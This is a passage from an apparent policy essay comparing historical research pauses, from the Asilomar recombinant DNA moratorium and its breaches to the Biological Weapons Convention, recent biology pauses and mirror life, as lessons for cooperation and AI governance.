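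The secrecy may have hurt the German programme. Later in 1940 German physicists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that Fermi's figure could have corrected their mistake and might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is a guess, and even with a working reactor Germany would have been a long way from a bomb, since it had no plutonium works on the scale of Hanford. The secrecy also misled the British, who were potential allies and also thought carbon an unlikely choice.

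The physicists stopped publishing but kept experimenting, so this was not a moratorium. They were trying to keep one side of a race from learning what the other knew. Their success is good evidence that scientists can keep secrets from an enemy in wartime, but little evidence of whether they would stop their own work.

### From one cancelled experiment to a public appeal

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory at Stanford, planned to put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described her plan on a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object because he feared that the bacteria might spread cancer through the population. Berg was indignant, but he consulted friends and colleagues and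 could not convince himself that there was no risk. In an old interview replayed in *Science, Interrupted* (2025), from the Science History Institute's podcast Distillations, he said he would have run the risk if he alone had faced it. He cancelled the experiment that December.

At first, few others could have done such work. The original procedure needed six enzymes, and Mertz thought no laboratory outside Stanford had them all. She reduced the number to two, and in 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California published a still simpler method. Berg said this method "made it possible for anybody to do anything", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), an article on his part in the controversy. Yi (2025), a historian of science, argues that the experiments of Mertz and another of Berg's students, John Morrow, set off fear and excitement.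 Morrow had worked with Cohen and Boyer, without telling Berg, to copy frog genes in bacteria.

In June 1973, most of the scientists at a Gordon Research Conference on nucleic acids voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The meeting's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote that some hybrid molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee to study the problem. The Academy chose Berg to lead it. Scientists had been asking for plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some were planning the same type of experiment that Berg had given up.

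Berg's committee published its appeal in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to form toxins, if those strains did not already have it. This type also included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with those combinations already existed in nature.
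- **Type 2:** joining any of the DNA of animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The committee asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria, and did not ask for limits on the rest of molecular biology. The pause would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The committee also asked the NIH to set up an advisory group and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. It admitted that its concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

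### The conference and the vote

About 150 people met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in the last week of February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, but the organisers also invited a few lawyers and 16 journalists. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the appeal, now wanted to end the pause with or without guidelines. The discussion stalled because nobody could measure the risks. On the last evening the lawyers frightened the audience by explaining that scientists and their institutions might be liable if anyone was harmed. The organisers then stayed up late writing a proposal.

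They decided to match the strictness of the precautions to the estimated risk. The table shows examples from the published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975).

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
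| Low | Putting frog DNA into bacteria | Also no pipetting by mouth, and restricted access |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria | Also gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, and bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to useful drugs | Also airlocks, showers on leaving, and treatment of exhaust air and waste |
| Too serious to attempt yet | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | None that the organisers thought adequate |

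The weakened bacteria were the most important new idea. The organisers expected them to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, because any that escaped would probably die. But scientists were still developing them. The conference therefore ended the pause but set stricter terms for copying mammalian genes. The 1974 appeal had only asked biologists to weigh such experiments carefully, and now they had to wait for a suitable strain.

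The organisers had meant to present the proposal as their own statement, because they didn't expect the conference to agree. Grace's study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), reports that the participants insisted on a vote and overwhelmingly supported the proposal. Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the original appeal, voted against the proposal, as did the eminent geneticist Joshua Lederberg. According to a later account based on what Cohen and Boyer said, the atmosphere was so unpleasant that some participants were afraid to vote as they wished. The organisers edited the text after the vote, which annoyed some of those who had approved it.

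### The NIH guidelines

The NIH's new advisory committee met as soon as the conference ended and adopted its recommendations as interim rules. The committee then spent more than a year on detailed guidelines. Most people who commented on an early draft thought it too lax, and others thought it too strict. The NIH issued the final version in June 1976.

The guidelines rated each type of experiment for physical and biological containment, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with the airlocks and showers used for the most dangerous known germs. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. At EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required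 the same kind of strain, but with animal feeding tests to confirm its safety.

Anyone who wanted NIH money had to follow its guidelines on recombinant DNA research. Companies did not have to, but Grace found that they did anyway. The NIH could amend the guidelines as evidence accumulated, and within a few years researchers had concluded that the dangers were minimal. The agency repeatedly relaxed the guidelines, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on the research.

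Scientists had hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians out, but the publicity initially drew them in. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted in 1976 for its own three-month halt, then turned the NIH guidelines into local law. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, though none became law. Berg told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and Watson called the moratorium a silly emotional response.

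### Why the pause held

Grace and the National Library of Medicine both state that every scientist observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the safer claim is that no violation is known. Researchers were tempted to break it because they had a powerful new method and important experiments to do, and whoever did them first would get the credit. The moratorium therefore held under competitive pressure, but it lasted only seven months.

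The pause held partly because few laboratories could do the work, and many of them wanted plasmids from the people who were calling for the pause. Berg routinely asked callers what they planned to do, and found that some had not thought about the risks at all. The field's small size also made it easier for scientists to shame each other.

The 11 people who signed the appeal included Berg, Cohen and Boyer, who had developed the techniques and had the most to lose by stopping. David Baltimore, another signatory, put aside his polio experiments. When the leaders in a field call for a pause, their rivals have less reason to suspect a trick to let somebody catch up. Szilard was in a much weaker position in 1939, when he had no job or home. He also relied on private letters and cables, while Berg's committee published its appeal in three leading journals, so biologists knew that their colleagues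 had read it too.

Funding is also often given as a reason scientists observed the moratorium. The NIH paid for most of this research in the United States, and Fredrickson (1991), who became the agency's director in 1975, notes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that it also supported laboratories in Europe. But as Grace points out, nobody enforced the moratorium. The threat of losing a grant better explains why scientists obeyed the guidelines from 1976 than why they stopped work in 1974, though some may have guessed that their main funder would care whether they stopped.

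Biologists also gave up little by pausing. Berg's committee kept the list of experiments short, partly so that other scientists would accept it, and most biologists could carry on with other work. They knew that a meeting early the next year would decide the next step. Watson had suggested announcing the meeting, partly to limit the delay. Joliot-Curie, by contrast, had received a request to hold back his results "until further notice". After Asilomar, laboratories that installed the right equipment could do experiments that had been off limits.

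The moratorium also held for two reasons that come from the nature of the race. A biologist who broke it to win credit would have had to publish, which would have revealed the breach. He could have worked in secret and published after the pause ended, but seven months would have given him only a modest lead. The danger was also closest to the people doing the experiments. If an altered germ escaped, the first victims would probably be the scientist's own students and technicians. In the race models, this kind of private risk makes people more careful. The physicists of 1939, by contrast, mainly feared what Hitler would do with their results, and a French physicist who published was in no more immediate danger than one who didn't.

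### Scientists as judges of their own risks

Many critics of Asilomar objected to who took part. Alex Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke there, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks of their experiments against the benefits, because that was a decision for society. Few participants were experts in public health or the environment, and nearly all had an interest in seeing the research continue.

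Grace found good evidence that this interest affected their judgment. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another of the organisers, noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Pollack, who had raised the alarm in 1971, said he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. This bias is a serious weakness in any system of self-regulation, and a reason to have scientists judge each other's experiments, as they did to some extent during the moratorium and at the conference.

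The organisers also excluded biological weapons and social questions such as the genetic engineering of people. Mertz had worried about eugenics from the start, and one working group at the conference called for a treaty against military uses. The historian Sheldon Krimsky complained that the participants considered only experiments they wanted to do themselves, and so ignored commercial uses and deliberate misuse. Berg and Baltimore answered that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. A four-day meeting that tried to settle the ethics of human engineering would probably have settled nothing. But an agreement about accidents gave no protection against governments that meant to cause harm, and the Soviet Union was already working on biological weapons.

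### A precaution against a danger that never appeared

Recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe, so it is hard to say how much good the pause did. Grace reports that experts still disagree about whether scientists should have known this in 1975. The lack of a disaster doesn't prove that the organisers prevented one, or that they were wrong, since a precaution can be sensible even if the danger is unlikely.

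Grace therefore asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Suppose dangerous organisms escape about once a month, and better containment halves the rate. If they cause stomach aches, this halves the number of stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, it delays the destruction by only about a month. The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their designers believed. Grace thinks the rules would have helped somewhat, but doubts that the scientists would have closed down a large part of their field on suspicion alone.

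The clearest benefit was better laboratory safety. Biochemists who had moved into the field often treated viruses like ordinary chemicals, and some transferred cultures by sucking them up a tube with only a cotton plug as a barrier. The new rules forced them to learn the habits of microbiologists. But the pause also delayed useful research, and Baltimore thinks the fuss over engineered organisms drew attention away from natural ones, which he considers more promising as weapons. MIRI, which published Grace's study, cautions that nobody had independently vetted the study's conclusions.

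In 2025 about 300 people gathered at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, said in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the original meeting had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoked in all sorts of ways. Capron, who attended in 1975, remembered that scientists who had come to discuss dangers queued for the payphone during breaks, most of them to call home about exciting new experiments they had just heard about.

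Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, thought it had been right to gather the experts in 1975, because so few people could do the work. He has since concluded that researchers should not make such decisions alone. The tools are now cheap and widely available, and he found it hard to imagine a similar meeting succeeding today. The organisers of the anniversary event tried to bring in a more varied group, including many scientists who were not yet born in 1975.

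The 1975 rules that ended the original pause are also poorly suited to some planned uses of the technology. They relied on airlocks and on bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab, neither of which is much use for an organism that people intend to release. John Marken, a researcher at Caltech, described plans for engineered microbes that would live in the open, such as bacteria that repair cracks in concrete.

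## What happened when pauses met commercial and military rivals

The biologists who followed the 1974–75 moratorium were competing mainly for credit. Within two years, some of the same laboratories were also competing for a product. Diabetics depended on insulin from cattle and pigs, but bacteria carrying a human insulin gene might make the human hormone instead. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, reports that the resulting drug later took over 60% of American insulin sales.

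A pause is harder to maintain when the paused work promises a bigger reward, and it can fail in three ways. A member may break the terms openly and accept the consequences, or break them secretly while appearing to comply. Someone who never accepted the terms may also do the work. Penalties can deter open violations if the violator has something to lose. Detecting secret violations requires inspectors or informants. Outsiders have broken no promise, so the only remedies are a law that covers everyone who does the work, or control over the materials they need.

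### A breach in San Francisco

Under the NIH guidelines of 1976, scientists could put mammalian genes into bacteria only with plasmids that the agency's director had certified. Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, had designed a plasmid, pBR322, that was easier to use than the certified ones. The NIH's advisory committee met four times a year, while the teams competing to clone the insulin gene sometimes worked around the clock.

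*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, describes what happened next. In January 1977 the committee provisionally approved pBR322 but wanted more safety data before certifying it. Boyer phoned his laboratory from Miami with the news, and a colleague passed it on to Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich apparently didn't know that approval and certification were different, and he started work. By early March he had copied the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene ever cloned.

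Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after his department chairman spoke to the NIH's deputy director. He repeated the experiment with another plasmid, which the NIH certified in April. The laboratory's directors announced the result at a press conference in May and did not mention the first attempt.

Cook-Deegan says the breach was inadvertent at first, but he also reports that Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that pBR322 was not certified, almost four weeks before he confirmed his success. In a later patent case, a federal judge found that the researchers had knowingly used the uncertified plasmid to save time and had then misstated which plasmid they used. The university disputed this, but on either account the researchers came to keep the breach secret.

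The rule did little for safety in this case. Tests completed in May showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was one of the safest combinations available, and the NIH certified it in July. Ullrich had switched to a less safe plasmid to comply. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists would have broken the guidelines more often if they had been more burdensome or harder to defend scientifically.

There were also strong reasons to keep quiet. Congress was considering much stricter controls that spring, and Cook-Deegan suggests that news of the breach might have helped them become law. The NIH's director was trying to keep the rules flexible, so the agency had little to gain from publicity either. The journalist Nicholas Wade revealed the breach in *Science* on 30 September. Competitors can be good monitors because they know how long the work should take. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported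 that scientists in the field were asking how the Californians had worked so fast under strict rules, when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments.

The penalties had little to do with how serious the offences were. The university and the NIH investigated the UCSF breach and took no further action. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, an outspoken critic of the guidelines, lost his funding for recombinant DNA work for five months because of missing paperwork. But investigators eventually cleared him of breaking the safety rules.

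In 1997 an appeals court held that breaching the guidelines was not material to the university's patent, although it rejected the disputed claims on other grounds. At least in that case, patent law offered a reward for coming first without penalizing researchers who broke a safety rule in the process.

### Porton Down and Genentech's warehouse

The rules were much stricter for human genes than for rat genes. To copy a human gene from human tissue, scientists needed the highest level of containment, which hardly anyone had outside military laboratories. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard got a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre, through its connections with Biogen, a new company. The drug company Eli Lilly sent Ullrich to one of its facilities in France, where the containment rules were slightly laxer. Contaminated materials helped ruin both attempts.

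Both teams left the United States because of its rules. Harvard needed a laboratory that was secure enough, while Lilly wanted a country with less strict rules. A national rule cannot easily stop companies from moving their research abroad as Lilly did.

The NIH guidelines did not require Genentech, which Boyer had founded in 1976 with the investor Robert Swanson, to move its work, because they did not cover synthetic DNA. Chemists working for the company at the City of Hope medical center near Los Angeles built the insulin gene from its chemical components instead of copying it from human tissue. Genentech did its cloning in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco until its managers sent the scientists to City of Hope to finish the work there. On 24 August 1978 the team produced human insulin in bacteria.

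It would be unfair to call this cheating, because a gene built from known components can't carry an unnoticed virus from the tissue, so there was a reasonable case for treating it more leniently. The exemption also doesn't fully explain why Genentech won. Stern gives much of the credit to Genentech's narrow focus, since university laboratories also had to train students and answer broader scientific questions. He thinks Ullrich would have finished after Genentech even if his work in France had succeeded. Gilbert's group might have finished at about the same time. When The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) appeared that November, Gilbert still hesitated to call the contest a race.

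Even without the exemption, the NIH would have had less influence over Genentech than over a university. Two of the City of Hope scientists had asked the agency to fund a first trial of their method on a simpler hormone, but it refused and Genentech paid instead. A funder that turns down a project often gives up its influence over how the work is done. Cook-Deegan describes the same effect in research on human embryos. When the US government stopped paying for work on in vitro fertilisation, private clinics continued it, and federal officials lost their most direct way to prevent bad practice.

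*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes a Senate bill from January 1980 that covered researchers who received no federal money. The bill would only have required them to notify the government of their genetic engineering work, but it did not become law.

Most companies followed the guidelines anyway, but this is weaker evidence for voluntary restraint than it seems, because the guidelines were becoming easier to follow. About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used a single laboratory strain of bacteria, and in 1981 the NIH exempted research with that strain. Companies that entered the field after that had few restrictions to follow.

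### Biopreparat and a treaty without inspectors

In June 1982 the NIH's advisory committee decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. Johnson explains that its members thought the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union had both joined, already covered such work. The Soviet Union had been violating the Convention since it came into force seven years earlier.

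The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, making or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. A British draft had also banned research and provided for site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a text without either. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

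Cross (2021) notes that American officials doubted the Soviet Union would accept inspection on its territory, and that the American negotiator called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement". The United States also had less reason to hold out for inspectors because President Nixon had ended its offensive programme in November 1969, and it was not going to build these weapons with or without a treaty.

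Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, finds that Soviet leaders planned a large weapons programme based on the new biotechnology, including the recombinant DNA methods that worried Paul Berg and his colleagues. They approved a major expansion of biological weapons work at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention.

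The programme included Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian in name. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Milton Leitenberg's testimony to the US House of Representatives, the ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran other major parts. Together they had between 40 and 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The scientists worked in secret for their own government, so the peer pressure that had helped keep biologists honest in 1974 was of little use.

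Outsiders saw some signs of the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, later admitted that an accident at a military laboratory had caused the outbreak, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet effort was far too large for peaceful or protective research. But Western governments had no right to inspect, so they could accuse the Soviet Union but not prove much.

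A senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and began to describe the Soviet biological weapons programme. He revealed what outside observers had been unable to confirm for years, but only seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* reports on Kremlin documents showing that officials decided to continue the concealment even after he defected.

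The Soviet leaders' motive for cheating matters for the theory of pooling. If they thought the Americans were cheating too, better information might have kept them in the agreement, as in an assurance game. If they simply wanted an advantage, they would have cheated on an honest partner as well. The United States had given them some reason to suspect cheating through a covert disinformation campaign in the late 1960s, which implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme.

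Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the campaign might have strengthened a Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their book. In later testimony, after describing interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the campaign had not affected the decision to violate the Convention. The Central Committee papers he consulted never mention the campaign, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. On this evidence, the wish for an advantage seems the more likely motive, though this is far from proven.

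Inspectors would have made the cheating harder, but much of the equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons, so they would have had to judge what the owners intended. The American consultants of 1946 had worried about the same problem. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell would also have seen companies' trade secrets and a country's defences against germs. States began negotiating an inspection protocol for the Convention in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would put sensitive information at risk without catching determined cheats.

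The consultants proposed international ownership of every dangerous facility. This is hardly feasible in biology, because too many hospitals, universities and drug companies have legitimate uses for the equipment.

The Convention is therefore the clearest case in this history of an agreement that began and did not hold. It failed even though the country the Soviet Union was racing against had already stopped. The end of the Soviet Union did not fully settle the matter. Russia says it has no biological weapons, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* reports that Western officials still have doubts about its compliance.

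### Pauses since 2012

Biologists and governments have since tried several other pauses, which differ mainly in who had the power to enforce them.

| Pause | Who called for it | Who could enforce it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on how bird flu might spread between mammals, 2012–13 | 39 influenza researchers | Nobody directly, though funders had influence | The researchers ended it after a year, but those with US funding had to wait for new federal rules |
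| New US funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, 2014–17 | US government | US government, for work it paid for | The government replaced it with case-by-case review |
| Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | Scientists, including the organisers of an international summit | National governments, where their laws covered it | He Jiankui announced a breach in 2018, and national restrictions remain |
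| Mirror life, from December 2024 | 38 scientists | Funders, and perhaps suppliers of materials | No end date |

The influenza researchers had less to lose from pausing than the table suggests. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had already made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among people. Both signed the call for a pause in January 2012, and journals published their results later that year, while the pause was still in force. They had to delay further experiments, but no one else could take credit for the ones they had already done.

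The pause was meant to last 60 days but went on for about a year. Anyone who joins a short pause takes this risk, because the questions that prompted it may take longer to settle than planned.

The US government's pause of October 2014 followed a series of accidents in its own laboratories. Officials could enforce it without inspectors by withholding funding. The pause initially halted 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted 10 of them. But the government could only ask privately funded researchers to stop, and it had even less influence over laboratories that other countries funded. American rules had left much the same gap for private research when Genentech started almost forty years earlier.

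### From Martin Cline to He Jiankui

Heritable genome editing makes changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that later generations can inherit. Scientists gave up very little under early limits on it, because nobody knew how to do it safely. By the late 1990s, as Cook-Deegan describes, Germany had made such changes a crime and Britain's licensing authority could not permit them. The NIH's committee said only that it would not consider proposals "at present", so it could change its mind without a new law.

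The limits began to matter when CRISPR made genes much easier to edit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 appeal, chaired the meeting.

He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, went ahead in secret. In November 2018, just before the next summit, he announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He seems to have expected acclaim, but he lost his university post, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

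An earlier case occurred in July 1980, when Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into the blood cells of two patients with an inherited disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The changes were not heritable. His university's review board considered his plans for over a year and rejected them just after he treated the second patient. Cook-Deegan reports that Cline had promised the Israeli hospital and both patients not to use recombinant DNA.

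A colleague at the NIH heard rumours, and the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story that October. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to many of his grant applications.

Cook-Deegan considers the penalty fitting because it mainly damaged the reputation that Cline had probably hoped to improve. Scientists who want credit must eventually reveal what they did, so institutions can usually punish them without employing many inspectors. But the punishment comes after the experiment, so it did not protect Cline's patients or the children born from He's embryos, and the prospect of it evidently did not deter He. Two decades before He's announcement, Cook-Deegan had concluded that research pauses "work well in general but may be violated by isolated individuals". A society might accept that record when the risk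 is limited to a few patients, but it would be a poor record if one experiment could start a pandemic.

China strengthened its criminal law on edited embryos in 2021, which addressed one gap, but companies may find others. In 2025 an American company called Preventive announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study embryo editing. Such research can be legal and careful, but private investors can fund work that public funders will not, as with insulin.

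### A call to stop before anyone can start

Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life uses only one form of each. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support such work, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. The signatories included some who had worked towards mirror cells, and Craig Venter, who had once raced the public genome project.

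The scientists thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so they made their appeal before any company had a product to protect or any laboratory was close to winning. Because of this timing, laboratories give up little by holding back, but it is also hard to tell whether the call will hold. In October 2026 it was less than two years old, and if the estimate is right, no laboratory could yet have broken it by making a mirror organism.

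A ban on mirror cells may be easier to enforce than the Biological Weapons Convention was. A mirror cell would have few uses that justified the danger, so finding one would leave little doubt about a violation. Making one would also require unusual materials, which suppliers could monitor. The earlier steps would be harder to police, because individual mirror molecules may make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly. Governments would have to draw a line between medical research and work towards a whole organism.

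The danger should also discourage cheating, since mirror bacteria would threaten the country that made them as much as any other. In the race models, a shared disaster gives even a selfish competitor some reason to be careful. But it is risky to rely on that. When anthrax escaped from the Soviet programme in 1979 and killed Soviet citizens, their government covered up the cause and kept the programme going.

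## What comparison across the cases can show

Nobody inspected either the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 or the Soviet laboratories that the Biological Weapons Convention covered from 1975. The Soviet Union broke its promise, but as far as anyone knows, the biologists kept theirs. Inspection can't explain that difference, but the two cases differed in many other ways. The table compares eight cases on nine features that might affect whether cooperation begins and lasts.

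| Feature | Wartime bomb project | Baruch Plan | CERN | Intelsat | ITER | Human Genome Project | Asilomar moratorium | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of the work | Very high | Very high | Low | Low, with rockets left out | Low | Low | Possible, but set aside | High |
| Gain from cheating | Large once the war ended | Very large | Small | Small | Small | Moderate (patents) | Moderate (credit) | Large |
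| Ease of detection | Easy between governments, hard for spies | Hard | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard until publication | Hard |
| Capable actors | Two allies | Two that mattered | No European state willing to build alone | One at first | Several | A few large centres | A few laboratories | Several states |
| Leverage of a common funder | None over the United States | None | None | None | None | Strong | Present but unused | None |
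| Symmetry between members | Low | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Low, since the United States had already stopped |
| Division of benefits | Largely up to the United States | Peaceful uses under licence | Published results | Returns by quota | Contracts by share | Free to everyone | None needed | Peaceful work still allowed |
| Time limit | None | None | None | Interim terms, with a target date of 1970 | No exit for ten years | Target date for finishing | About seven months | None |
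| Capable outsiders | Germany (feared), Soviet Union | None at first | American and Soviet laboratories | Soviet Union | Private companies | Celera | Few known | A few non-members |

Many of these entries depend on judgment. For example, the Asilomar organisers set military uses aside, but Soviet planners were interested in the same techniques.

### Proposed causes and their exceptions

The success of pooled research may depend less on whether the work is military than on whether one member can use the results against another. Low military value is the obvious explanation for CERN's long life, but Britain and the United States, as allies, pooled the most important military research of their time during the Second World War. Even rivals have cooperated on work closely tied to weapons. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives the example of 1988, when the United States and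 the Soviet Union jointly developed and tested seismic monitoring to check compliance with a 1974 treaty on nuclear tests. This helped each side detect the other's explosions but gave neither a lead.

Pooling should also hold better when members gain little by cheating, and at CERN, publication meant that members had little to gain from working in secret. But members also leave for reasons unrelated to gaining a lead. In 1979 NASA and the European Space Agency agreed that each would build a spacecraft for a joint mission to study the Sun's poles. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, NASA cancelled its spacecraft after its science budget was cut by more than a fifth and it had to choose between that mission and others, including the Hubble telescope. The Europeans complained that NASA had breached the agreement, and went ahead with one spacecraft instead of two.

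The genome project supports the idea that cooperation lasts when cheating is easy to detect, because anyone could look for missing data online. The 1974 moratorium does not support it, since a biologist could have broken the moratorium unnoticed, at least until he published. It better illustrates how having few capable actors can help cooperation. But in 1939 only two groups, in Paris and New York, were doing the crucial fission experiments, and they failed to agree on secrecy.

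A shared funder helped make German laboratories release their genome data. The NIH had similar power over university biologists in 1977, but researchers in San Francisco still used an uncertified plasmid that year and kept quiet about it. A funder's leverage depends on whether it finds out about violations and wants to punish them.

The idea that agreements hold better between equal members fits the Soviet-American arms agreements of 1972, when both sides had large arsenals. Intelsat is the exception, since it lasted for decades even though the United States began with most of the votes. Unequal members may stay together if each has something the others want.

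Dividing the benefits has helped keep ITER's members in the project, since their own companies get the contracts. The genome project kept its members without dividing the benefits, and gave its data to everyone, including a company that was trying to beat it.

The 1974 moratorium is the strongest evidence in favor of a time limit. However, influenza researchers kept to their 2012 pause long after it was due to end, and CERN has lasted for seventy years with no end date.

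Capable outsiders seem to have weakened Intelsat, whose members lost interest once they could buy the same service elsewhere or build it themselves. But CERN has lasted despite having rivals almost from the start. *Science4Peace* (2025), a plea for continued scientific cooperation, notes that the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna opened in 1956, two years after CERN.

The moratorium held without inspectors, and cooperation on the solar mission failed even though nobody stood to gain a secret lead. These exceptions don't show that inspectors or the temptation to seek a secret lead are unimportant, because both could still affect how often cooperation holds.

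### What other comparisons found

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of international institutions to ask whether one body or several should govern a new technology. They identified six considerations and illustrated each with examples.

Two of the six favour a single body. A single body has more political power, whereas governments negotiating environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with the World Trade Organization. Governments can also take part more easily in one body than in hundreds of overlapping environmental treaties, which burden them with meetings and reports.

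A single central body is slow to create and hard to change, and it faces a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. For example, negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement included few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

The effects of the last two considerations depend on the design. When there are several bodies, governments can take an issue to whichever suits them. Rich countries did this to get the intellectual property rules they wanted, but campaigners also did it to get a ban on landmines. Separate bodies may also become coordinated, as trade agreements did before they merged into the World Trade Organization, though that took decades.

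Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be useful but that a bad one could be worse than none. Their examples make the arguments on each side plausible but don't measure how much each one matters. To show that central institutions are slow, they compare the tariff talks of 1947, in which 19 countries agreed on a 26% cut in 8 months, with the round that began in 1986, in which 125 parties took 91 months to agree on 38%. The later talks also sought a larger cut and covered many more subjects, which could also explain some of the delay. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their examples of strong institutions, which had American support and may simply have reflected American power.

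*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these cases because influential people already cited them as models and because they differ from one another. He compared their risks, their military and civilian uses, how hard it is for newcomers to compete, and whether they depend on physical things that governments can control. He found no perfect model for AI, but he stresses lasting agreement on norms, the difficulty of controlling knowledge and software, and cooperation between governments and companies.

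Vermeer's history of encryption is especially useful because it shows agreement being reached and then lost in one field. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding research on cryptography. In 1979 the NSA began talking to academics instead, and they agreed on a limited security review. That consensus faded over the next two decades, and the government dismantled most of its export restrictions within a few years of a critical report in 1996. Vermeer partly blames officials for failing to keep companies involved. But banks and online shops had also come to need strong encryption, so the restrictions would have become more costly even if officials had kept talking.

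He also contrasts the 1974 moratorium with later calls to halt heritable genome editing, which failed to stop He Jiankui. The biologists of 1974 found it easier to agree, he suggests, because they discussed only technical safety, while the later debate included ethics. But the later debate also involved more people and more money, as he points out, so comparing the two cases cannot show how much the ethical questions mattered.

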